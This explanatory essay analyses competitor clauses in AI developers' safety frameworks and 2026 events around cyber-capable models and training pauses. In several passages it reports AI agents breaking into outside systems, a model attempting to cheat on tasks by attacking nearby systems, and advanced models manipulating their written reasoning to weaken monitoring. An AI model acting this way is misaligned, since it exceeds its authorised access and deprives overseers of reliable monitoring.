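*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. GovAI is the research institute where Williams and colleagues work.

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, had only a narrow exception for competitors. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", but only after consulting government authorities. Williams and colleagues quote the policy's example, in which "a clearly bad actor" was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to prevent it.

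In October 2024, Anthropic introduced a broader clause that no longer required the other developer to be a bad actor. It applied if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, because its models would add little risk. If it did, it would also acknowledge the total risk from AI systems, including its own, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

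OpenAI published its clause six months later. Anthropic's clause was looser because it could apply before the rival had crossed the threshold and did not require Anthropic to stay more protective than the rival.

Since version 3.0, in February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally". For example, it recommends that once AI greatly speeds up AI research, developers make a strong argument that even users backed by the most powerful states could not use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. For itself, Anthropic mostly promises work towards safety at that point: ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and published reports on the results.

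This made the old exception unnecessary, because a company that hasn't promised to keep its safeguards high doesn't need a clause that lets it lower them.

Competitors now have the opposite effect, because they determine when Anthropic promises to do more. Appendix A of version 3.1, which took effect in April 2026, contains three commitments. Two concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. The last two rows of this table are based on what those two commitments omit.

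| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it commits to |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all those with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
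| At least one has such a model, or is close, and can't make the argument | No commitment to delay |
| Too little evidence to tell | No firm commitment to delay; Anthropic uses its best judgment |

The remaining commitment covers individual safeguards. If a competitor adopts one that is significantly better than Anthropic's, and Anthropic could do the same at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

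Uncertainty about rivals therefore has opposite effects at the two companies. OpenAI needs proof that a rival is careless before it may lower its safeguards, whereas Anthropic has to wait only if it has proof that its rivals are careful or far behind. Anthropic's proof becomes harder to get as the number of competitors grows. If it is 90% sure that each of four competitors is careful, and the uncertainties are independent, it is only 66% sure that all four are.

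Anthropic must publish an analysis if it concludes that the industry's AI systems pose a high risk and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is relatively small. The analysis must cover how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. Normally the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it themselves.

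After readers questioned the wording of version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy did not require it.

On December 2, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of its policy, from July, as current. That version kept an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Anthropic's announced changes in versions 3.2 and 3.3 concerned outside review, the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, and reporting. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, groups the recent changes to the policy under five headings, none of which mentions competitors.

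### The commitments may now apply

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automating AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. Anthropic's models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI could plausibly be a main reason capabilities were improving twice as fast as they otherwise would. Anthropic based its decision on the pace of progress, and on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this.

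Appendix A covers both models Anthropic already has and those it "will imminently develop", so the commitments may apply even if Mythos 5.2 falls short. Whether they do depends on how soon the future models arrive, which Anthropic did not disclose, and on its competitors. If OpenAI or Google is close behind and cannot make a strong argument for safety, Anthropic is in the third row of the table and has not promised to delay. Anthropic said in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications".

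On November 30, Anthropic announced that it would delay the public release of a new model by six weeks. It also limited its employees' use of the model, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Dario Amodei said that the filters against misuse were not yet good enough for a more capable model, and that the delay could be extended if progress by January was unsatisfactory. These reasons concern Anthropic's own safeguards, and a company could give them under almost any framework.

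As of early December 2026, no company appears to have announced lowering its safeguards under a competitor clause. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, it had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out plans to strengthen safeguards during training in response, including the pause described in the next section. The lack of announcements doesn't show that competitors had no influence, because a company can take a rival into account without invoking a clause, as OpenAI's advisory group may.

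### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, did not compare its safeguards with competitors'. In February 2025, the company wrote that its adoption of the recommended measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Williams and colleagues found that the company had removed this line by September 2025 but kept a narrower version, under which it could adjust its security levels if its model was not meaningfully different from publicly available models with weaker security.

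The narrower version is easier to defend. Security here mainly means preventing theft of a model's weights, and a thief gains little by stealing them when an equally capable model is easy to obtain. This reasoning is weaker for usage filters, because a second unfiltered chatbot may reach people the first did not.

Meta's framework of February 2025 makes a competitor relevant at an earlier stage, because its thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A model is critical only if the threatened event would not happen "without this particular model".

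Suppose Meta and a rival each have a model that could guide a terrorist through the same attack. Read literally, this definition means that neither model meets the threshold, because the attack could still happen with the other one, although either model would meet it if it were the only one. Each of Parfit's two killers could make the same excuse. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice, so Meta may not follow the literal reading.

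In biology, OpenAI compares the help a model gives with the tools available in 2021, so a competitor's release can't change whether the model crosses the threshold. The release can change only the safeguards OpenAI then requires, and under section 4.3 of its framework, OpenAI must tell the public if it changes them. If a company instead sets its threshold by what competitors' models can do, its own model may never cross that threshold, and the company may have nothing to announce.

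Microsoft and Amazon also compare a model with what is already available when they assess its capabilities. Microsoft considers how much the model adds to existing tools and information, "including currently available open-weights models". Amazon looks for a material improvement over public research or existing tools, "such as internet search". Williams and colleagues point out that these tools might include other companies' models, though Amazon does not say so.

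### The case for having such a clause

The companies argue that safeguards have drawbacks and sometimes achieve little. OpenAI reasons that a rival's poorly protected model raises the risk to the world and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. If a hacker can get the same help elsewhere, a strict filter mainly inconveniences honest users.

Anthropic makes a different argument for giving up its unilateral promise. Its old policy aimed to keep the absolute risk from its own models acceptable, whatever others did. It now thinks the risk that matters to society is the combined risk from all developers, and that a lone pause could let the least careful company set the pace of AI development.

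Anthropic's argument gives a careful company a reason to keep developing AI, but not a reason to become less careful. A company that weakens its safeguards to keep up loses some of the advantage that made its presence worthwhile. The argument therefore supports Anthropic's refusal to promise a pause better than it supports the clause it had in 2024, which allowed it to lower safeguards.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, adds that a careful company can improve other companies' practices. He tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. After a few do this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in that practice. He thinks this "Race to the Top" works better if Anthropic leads, but admits that a leader also accelerates the field.

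Amodei has an interest in this account and offers no measurements, but Williams and colleagues make a similar point against competitor clauses. They argue that strong safeguards do not always put a company at a disadvantage, because higher standards may help it win customers' trust, attract better staff and partners, and be ready for new regulations before its rivals.

Williams and colleagues also compare AI with other industries. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers. In European transport, by contrast, a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, requires a new system to be at least as safe as the current state of the art. Anthropic's promise to adopt a competitor's better safeguards resembles this principle.

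Biosecurity is a closer parallel to the companies' argument. If several laboratories already work with a virus, officials may consider the added risk from one more laboratory fairly low. But governments supervise those laboratories strictly, and the new laboratory would not normally be allowed to copy the least careful one.

### What a company has to verify

Before a company can say that lowering its safeguards would make little difference, Williams and colleagues argue, it has to establish three things:

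1. The rival's model has crossed the capability threshold.
2. The rival lacks equivalent safeguards.
3. Lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk.

If a company is 80% sure of each, and the uncertainties are independent, it has only a 51% chance of being right about all three.

The dangerous mistake in the first step is overestimating the rival's model, for instance because the rival tested it in a way that makes the scores impossible to compare. Companies have sometimes tested one another's models, which helps, but a company can struggle to judge even its own progress. Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 report that its research was speeding up by less than a factor of 2. METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures and considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, as Zinner reports. Most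 of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. An outsider is unlikely to judge Anthropic's progress better than people who have access to its private data and still disagree.

The second step goes wrong if a company underestimates its rival's safeguards. Two companies can get the same protection in different ways, such as filtering a model's training data or filtering its answers, so the absence of a familiar safeguard is weak evidence that a rival's protection is worse. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work. Without such measures, a company can only offer an opinion about whose safeguards are more protective. It may also be biased in favour of its own methods, especially if it would save money by concluding that the rival's are worse.

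For the third step, a company must decide what counts as a meaningful increase, a term OpenAI's framework does not define. It must also work out which safeguards it could weaken, and by how much, without exceeding that limit. The answer depends on the kind of harm.

Companies sometimes make verification harder to slow their rivals down. Anthropic removed forecasts about its future models from the public version of its risk report, explaining that some of the redacted information could accelerate other AI developers. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but a competitor that wanted to match Anthropic's caution would know less about what to match.

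### Three companies and five safeguard levels

An example shows what OpenAI's promise to stay more protective achieves. Suppose companies A, B and C have equally capable models, with safeguards rated from 1 (weakest) to 5 (strongest). At level 5, a model has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, and the chance doubles with each level down. All three companies start at level 5, then C drops to level 2.

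| Situation | A | B | C | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before C's change | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.3% |
| Only C lowers its safeguards | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1.0% |
| A and B stay one level above C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1.6% |
| A and B match C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.4% |

The totals simply add the three risks, which is close enough when the risks are small and independent.

If A and B may match C's safeguards but go no lower, the total risk rises to 2.4%. If they must stay more protective than C, they can go no lower than level 3, and the total is 1.6%. That requirement prevents a good deal of harm. But A and B could still each give up two levels of protection while describing themselves as more careful than C, and this would raise the risk by more than half after C has already raised it.

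OpenAI's other main condition, that the overall risk must not rise meaningfully, might not stop this if each company judges only the increase from its own move. Suppose each company treats any increase smaller than a third as not meaningful. A's move raises the total risk from 1.0% to 1.3%, and B's raises it from 1.3% to 1.6%. Both moves meet the condition, although together they raise the risk by 60%.

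Williams and colleagues warn that safety standards could decline suddenly or gradually. In a sudden decline, one company abandons the standard and the others lower theirs at the same time to avoid a disadvantage, so the least responsible company sets the standard for all. In a gradual decline, small changes add up unnoticed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had warned of a similar "risk creep".

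The promise to stay more protective limits the sudden decline. If every company keeps it and judges its rivals correctly, the lowest level in the industry can't fall, because a company can only move down if it stays above a rival that is already lower. C is at the bottom, so it has no such rival to cite. A race to the bottom can then happen only if a company ignores the rule. If C ignores it again and drops to level 1, A and B may move down to level 2.

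Mistakes can restart the race even when every company intends to comply. Suppose all three companies are at level 5 again, but A and B each underestimate the other's safeguards by two levels. Each lowers its own safeguards in turn, believing they are still stronger than the other's. A thinks B is at 3 and drops to 4. B thinks A is at 2 and drops to 3. A then thinks B is at 1 and drops to 2.

The fall at each step equals the error minus the safety margin, or 2 − 1 = 1 level here. A company can therefore protect itself by keeping a margin larger than its likely error. OpenAI promises a margin but doesn't say how large it will be. Its promise to share supporting information should also help, because B could see A's reasoning and correct it if B was willing to reveal its own safeguards.

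If C returns to level 5 after A and B have moved down to 3, A may have to follow. OpenAI promises to "keep" its safeguards more protective than the rival's, which suggests that A could no longer rely on the exception and would have to restore its safeguards. But OpenAI set no deadline for restoring them. Rebuilding a safeguard could take months, and by then A may have customers who depend on the looser rules.

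### Defenders and critics of Anthropic's change

Anthropic can fairly say that its earlier promise was never absolute. It could always revise the policy, which since 2023 had included at least some exception for cases where another developer behaved dangerously. If Anthropic would have abandoned an expensive pause once its rivals moved ahead, outsiders are better off knowing that in advance.

The new policy also adds some requirements. Anthropic must publish regular reports on the overall risk from its models. It must acknowledge when it thinks a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from competitors' models. It also sets public goals for its safety work and grades itself on them. These duties would make it harder for Anthropic to privately rely on a comparison with competitors.

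Supporters can also point to delays that cost the company money. In October 2026, Amodei defended his record by saying that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months (Constantin, 2026, *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*). The six-week delay followed in November.

A promise to pause is most useful when a company would prefer not to pause, and Anthropic's new policy removes the promise in just that case. Anthropic made the change in February 2026 and said then that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Nine months later, it announced that it had met one of its most serious thresholds. By the test that Barkett and colleagues proposed, this counts against Anthropic, whose main stated reason for the change was what competitors might do.

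Others object to Anthropic's whole strategy. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that in November the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself. Amodei thinks a general halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He does want the industry to slow down, and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely.

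The delays show that Anthropic will make some sacrifices for safety, but not what it would do if waiting meant falling well behind. A delay of weeks or a few months is a much smaller sacrifice than the open-ended pause in its original policy, and Johnson understood Amodei to be suggesting that Anthropic would not stand alone while competitors passed it. The new policy is probably a more accurate forecast of Anthropic's behaviour than the old one. It also gives competitors less reason to expect restraint from Anthropic, which matters if they would hold back only when others do.

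### What European and Californian law adds

GovAI notes that companies' frameworks became a foundation for laws on advanced AI, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. A company's own rules, including any exceptions, can therefore gain some legal force.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. It treats security, such as protecting weights from theft, separately from safety measures, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests. Williams and colleagues conclude that a company appears to be allowed to compare its model with open-weight models when deciding on security, but that it is less clear whether it may use a competitor's model to justify weaker safety measures. One of them, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the Code, so the text probably does leave this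 point unclear.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version with their reasons. The act lets them choose their own thresholds and safeguards, so a developer could include a clause that allows it to respond to a competitor's weaker safeguards, invoke that clause and still comply.

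OpenAI has a separate document for these laws, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It covers risks such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, a much lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI will not release a model if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, and the rules for accepting risk and choosing safeguards make no exception for cases where a competitor's safeguards are weaker.

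This may limit what OpenAI can do under section 4.3. If it lowered its safeguards to just above those of a careless rival, and the remaining risk became unacceptable, it would violate the framework that California requires it to follow. But OpenAI decides what risk is acceptable and can revise the framework, so it sets this limit itself.

A legal minimum would bind the careless company too. In the example, if the law required level 4, C could not drop to level 2, and the total risk could not exceed 0.6% even if all three companies did the least that the law allowed. Amodei has proposed US legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the pace of development. Such a law would not solve the problem if C operated in a country where it did not apply.

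## Cyber-capable models in 2026: limited releases, rivals' responses and a training pause

The competitor clauses in safety frameworks matter only once rivals have equally dangerous models. In cybersecurity, Anthropic and OpenAI reached that point in spring 2026. Both then gave more people access to their models. In the summer, both paused some of their training after their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

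### Who got access, and why

By April 7, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Anthropic said the software industry needed time to prepare. It also expected other models to have similar abilities soon, and argued that defenders therefore needed a head start. Developers often use the same prediction to justify releasing a model.

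OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks later. Altman dismissed Anthropic's restrictions as "fear-based marketing", according to Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site that cites TechCrunch. Days later, on May 7, OpenAI introduced a restricted model of its own, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for vetted teams that protect critical infrastructure.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses to write working code that exploits a known flaw. Verified security teams get more help with defensive work, and users of the Cyber version get the fewest refusals, though OpenAI did not intend that version to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. OpenAI justified the release by citing defenders' needs and did not mention Mythos. It also built on its existing access programme, so the resemblance to Anthropic's approach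 doesn't prove that OpenAI was copying.

OpenAI gave more people access to its cyber model than Anthropic gave to Mythos. Anthropic had limited Mythos to roughly 40 organisations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Opens Cyber Model to EU While Anthropic Keeps Mythos Restricted*. It later added about 150 more in over fifteen countries, according to its product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted users. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 routes risky requests to a less capable one. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic said in April that wider access would depend on building good enough safeguards. In June, it said it had built them. Anthropic stated this condition before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, so it did not invent the condition to justify catching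 up. Competition may still have affected how soon Anthropic considered the safeguards good enough, but no source links the June release to OpenAI's.

### Were the models comparable?

The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 3, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams, Racing Anthropic’s Mythos*. GPT-5.5 did slightly better on individual expert-level tasks.

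Ten attempts are too few to tell whether the two models are equally good. Two models that each succeed 25% of the time would differ by at least one success in about four out of five such comparisons, so the institute's result is consistent with equal ability. But the result would also not be very surprising if the true rates were 10% and 40%. A model with a 10% rate succeeds at least twice in ten attempts 26% of the time, and one with a 40% rate succeeds three times or fewer 38% of the time.

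Other results also support describing the two companies' models as "comparable" in capability that spring. In June, an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known software flaws, and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026).

It was a poor description of what the public could get from them. The model available through an ordinary ChatGPT account refused much of what Mythos would do for a vetted user. Anthropic could have cited GPT-5.5 to show that the ability existed elsewhere, but not that opening Mythos to everyone would give the public nothing new.

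Later comparisons are less reliable. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on the cybersecurity test CyScenarioBench, against 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, but each laboratory's scores come from a different set of tasks. The UK institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its September release, but Anthropic reportedly did not give the institute early access to Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

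Open-weight models were popular but further behind. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that in July, Chinese ones held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The same month, the UK institute estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cybersecurity. If that gap held, an open-weight model would have matched Mythos Preview between early August and early November. In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which Anthropic called a major cyberattack risk. Defenders who got Mythos in April therefore probably had a head start of some months.

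### When the government decides

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw both, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The controls barred Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use the models. On July 1, with the government's approval, Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations.

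OpenAI released its updated GPT-5.5-Cyber during those weeks. Axios could not establish why OpenAI could go ahead while Anthropic could not, and neither OpenAI nor the White House answered its questions. Lawfare reports that the government did ask OpenAI to limit the initial release of its next model, GPT-5.6, and that OpenAI agreed.

A follower can learn very little about a model's safety from a withdrawal like this. Anthropic had judged its models safe enough to release, and nothing suggests that it changed its mind in three days. The withdrawal was evidence of what officials thought, and they did not explain why they treated two similar models differently. The return of Mythos 5 was likewise evidence that officials had allowed it, not that there were new test results.

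The table lists the main reason that each company gave for its decisions about access.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic limits Mythos Preview to selected partners | Time for defenders to fix software |
| May 7 | OpenAI offers GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted teams | Defenders' needs |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public | Better safeguards |
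| July 1 | Anthropic restores Mythos 5 to some US organisations | Government approval |
| Early September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | Better safeguards |

Neither company is known to have justified any of these steps by pointing to a rival's model. Such "already out there" reasoning may have come up in private, but both companies' public statements focused on safeguards and defenders.

### OpenAI pauses, then resumes

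On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Right after the attack, it stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters. It then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

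Meanwhile, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model called Astra, which had played no part in the attack. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in its safety framework. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

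OpenAI described the training pause in detail on August 18. The pause had been costly, and the new monitoring systems needed about 20% as much computing power as the models they monitored. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*), but said the attack had made the work more urgent.

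OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28. Its *Path to Astra* (2026), published four days later, says the new safety and security requirements were by then in place, though some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. OpenAI now rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to reach that level, but judged the safeguards sufficient for release. It began releasing the model within days, at first giving only a small group of testers access to its advanced cybersecurity abilities.

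OpenAI based this judgment on its own tests and cited no rival's release. When people tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra didn't refuse the remaining 8.5% of attempts, OpenAI also relied on filters and monitoring. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking nearby systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of runs, and Astra in none.

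The second result is fairly good evidence, because the predecessor's failures show the test can detect this kind of misconduct. It is weaker evidence about kinds of misconduct that the test gave no opportunity for.

Another safeguard is monitoring, which OpenAI does partly by reading the reasoning that Astra writes out as it works. But days after the release began, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the company's ability to rely on this method was "progressively diminishing". According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, one reason is that advanced models such as Astra can manipulate their written reasoning.

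### How rivals responded

Anthropic reacted to news of the Hugging Face attack before either company had announced a pause. It checked more than 141,000 of its cybersecurity test runs, Axios reported, and disclosed its models' break-ins on July 30. A week later, Meta confirmed a similar break-in to Fortune (2026). Like Anthropic, Meta blamed a test environment that an outside company had built.

On August 14, Anthropic published a risk report, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) concluded that the company was not slowing development broadly. Anthropic argued that it would not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in the report. When OpenAI described its pause four days later, Axios' *AI+* (2026) wrote that OpenAI had backed down first and that the two companies were diverging publicly.

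The developers had diverged less than it seemed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, disclosed that the company had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, along with some cybersecurity tests. Most of this training had resumed by then, and Anthropic said it had used the time to build better monitoring.

Anthropic probably wasn't imitating OpenAI. Its pause had lasted several weeks and was mostly over by August 31, so it must have begun at about the start of the month, well before OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic could have heard of OpenAI's pause earlier, because Altman had already said by July 30 that the attack had forced OpenAI to stop some training. But Anthropic gave its own incidents as the reason for its pause, and they were reason enough. It did learn from OpenAI that such an attack was possible,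 which led it to search its own records and find the incidents.

By early September, only OpenAI and Anthropic among the leading laboratories had revealed a pause, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. The responses of the others were mixed:

- **Google:** Demis Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind until August, had called in July for a US standards body that could coordinate a slowdown if tests revealed major risks, Semafor reported. Google announced no pause of its own.
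- **Meta:** The company launched a coding agent in the same week that its break-in became public, as The Stack noted. Days later, Mark Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay arguing that people with understandable concerns about AI often overlook its benefits.
- **xAI:** The company is not known to have responded to the pause. Its founder, Elon Musk, later endorsed a call by Amodei to slow AI development, according to Chen (2026), in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears*, though the report gives little detail.
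- **Chinese developers:** None is known to have responded either. In late July, before OpenAI described its pause, Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, found no sign that Beijing wanted to slow down. Xi Jinping had just urged countries to embrace open-source AI.

Meta is the most useful comparison because it had a similar incident and saw what its rivals did. It disclosed no pause, so restraint did not visibly spread to it.

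Some people credited the pauses to an open letter instead. In late July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to help build a way to slow AI development. After the two companies disclosed their pauses, Roon, a popular commentator widely thought to work at OpenAI, called the pauses a possible "success story" for the letter. The letter may have helped, but within a few days of its release, Altman was describing OpenAI's pause as a result of the attack.

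### Why a pause is hard to interpret

Unlike a model release, which customers notice, a pause in training can stay secret. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month while it repaired them. It told the public four months later.

Outsiders therefore can't infer much from a company's silence. Suppose that in mid-August an observer saw a 50% chance that Anthropic had paused some training, and a 30% chance that, if it had, it would have announced the pause by then. Silence would lower the observer's estimate of a pause only to 41% (0.35 divided by 0.85). One commentator quoted by SmarterX correctly guessed that Anthropic was slowing down without saying so.

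Developers can just as easily see restraint where there is none. Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late in August, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Google was also losing senior researchers to competitors, and it had not said it was holding the model back for safety. A rival that took the delay for caution would probably have been wrong.

A pause, unlike a release of open weights, can also be reversed, and a company can do this without telling anyone. OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28 but didn't announce this until September 1. Any developer that had stopped to match OpenAI would have spent those four days holding back alone.

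The word "pause" can also describe very different amounts of restraint. OpenAI stopped one kind of training on some models for two weeks, while other research and product work continued. OpenAI had not published an original release date for Astra, so outsiders cannot tell how much the pause delayed the model.

A pause may reflect a problem that only one company has. In *Will Anthropic slow down?*, Heath (2026) offered several explanations for why OpenAI seemed to be pausing and Anthropic did not. Anthropic might have been better at making its models behave, its models might have been less capable and so not yet shown the same problems, or it might have seen warning signs that it had not disclosed. Each explanation would have called for a different response from a third company.

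Suppose a developer initially puts the chance that everyone's training methods share a serious flaw at 20%, and a rival would pause 80% of the time if there were such a flaw. If rivals would pause for other reasons 20% of the time when there is no flaw, one rival's pause raises the developer's estimate to 50%, and pauses by two rivals raise it to 80%. If they would pause for other reasons 60% of the time, one pause raises the estimate only to 25%, and two raise it to 31%.

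Both companies may have paused for reasons of their own, since both had leaky test environments to repair and were preparing to sell shares to the public. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, but also that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. Still, both companies traced their models' misconduct partly to flaws in reinforcement learning. Other developers use the same kind of training, so they could learn more from this explanation than from the pauses.

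### Does a pause relieve the pressure on rivals?

A pause could also spread through competition. If OpenAI stops for a while, Anthropic loses less by stopping too. But Anthropic could instead use the time to get ahead. One analyst told Axios this was likely if Anthropic did not commit to a pause.

The developer from the earlier examples needs at least a 20% chance of safety to release if holding back would lose it customers worth 2. Suppose the rival pauses and that loss falls to 1. The developer now needs at least a 40% chance, so if it puts the chance at 30%, it will hold back as well.

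But a release may also win more customers while the rival is paused. If the gain from a safe release doubles to 4, the developer needs only a 29% chance of safety, so it releases after all. A rival's pause therefore encourages a developer to hold back only if it reduces the fear of falling behind more than it increases the gain from releasing.

A short pause is unlikely to do either for long. OpenAI said from the start that it would eventually release Astra, so its rivals had no reason to expect a lasting break from competition.

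Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the letter's signatories acknowledged no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. Under an agreement on such pacing, each company would know when the others had stopped, for how long and on what conditions.

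Governments had not created one by the autumn. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Pachocki wrote that month that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until developers shared safety standards. He also thought the need to build defences was the best argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly.

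### The cryptography findings

At the end of the year, the question was whether companies should hold back research, rather than a model. On December 2, the US National Security Agency urged organisations to replace vulnerable encryption sooner, citing private disclosures from AI companies. The New York Times then reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency.

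On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported these to the government and said there was no immediate threat to the public. The newer standards, designed to resist quantum computers, do not have these weaknesses.

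The companies did not announce a pause or say whether the agency had asked for one. Three days later, the NSA disputed the reports, according to Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026).

The dispute may be smaller than it sounds. The companies had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. These measures moved partway towards the small, closely supervised team in the reported request, although the companies still intended to keep testing what their models could do.

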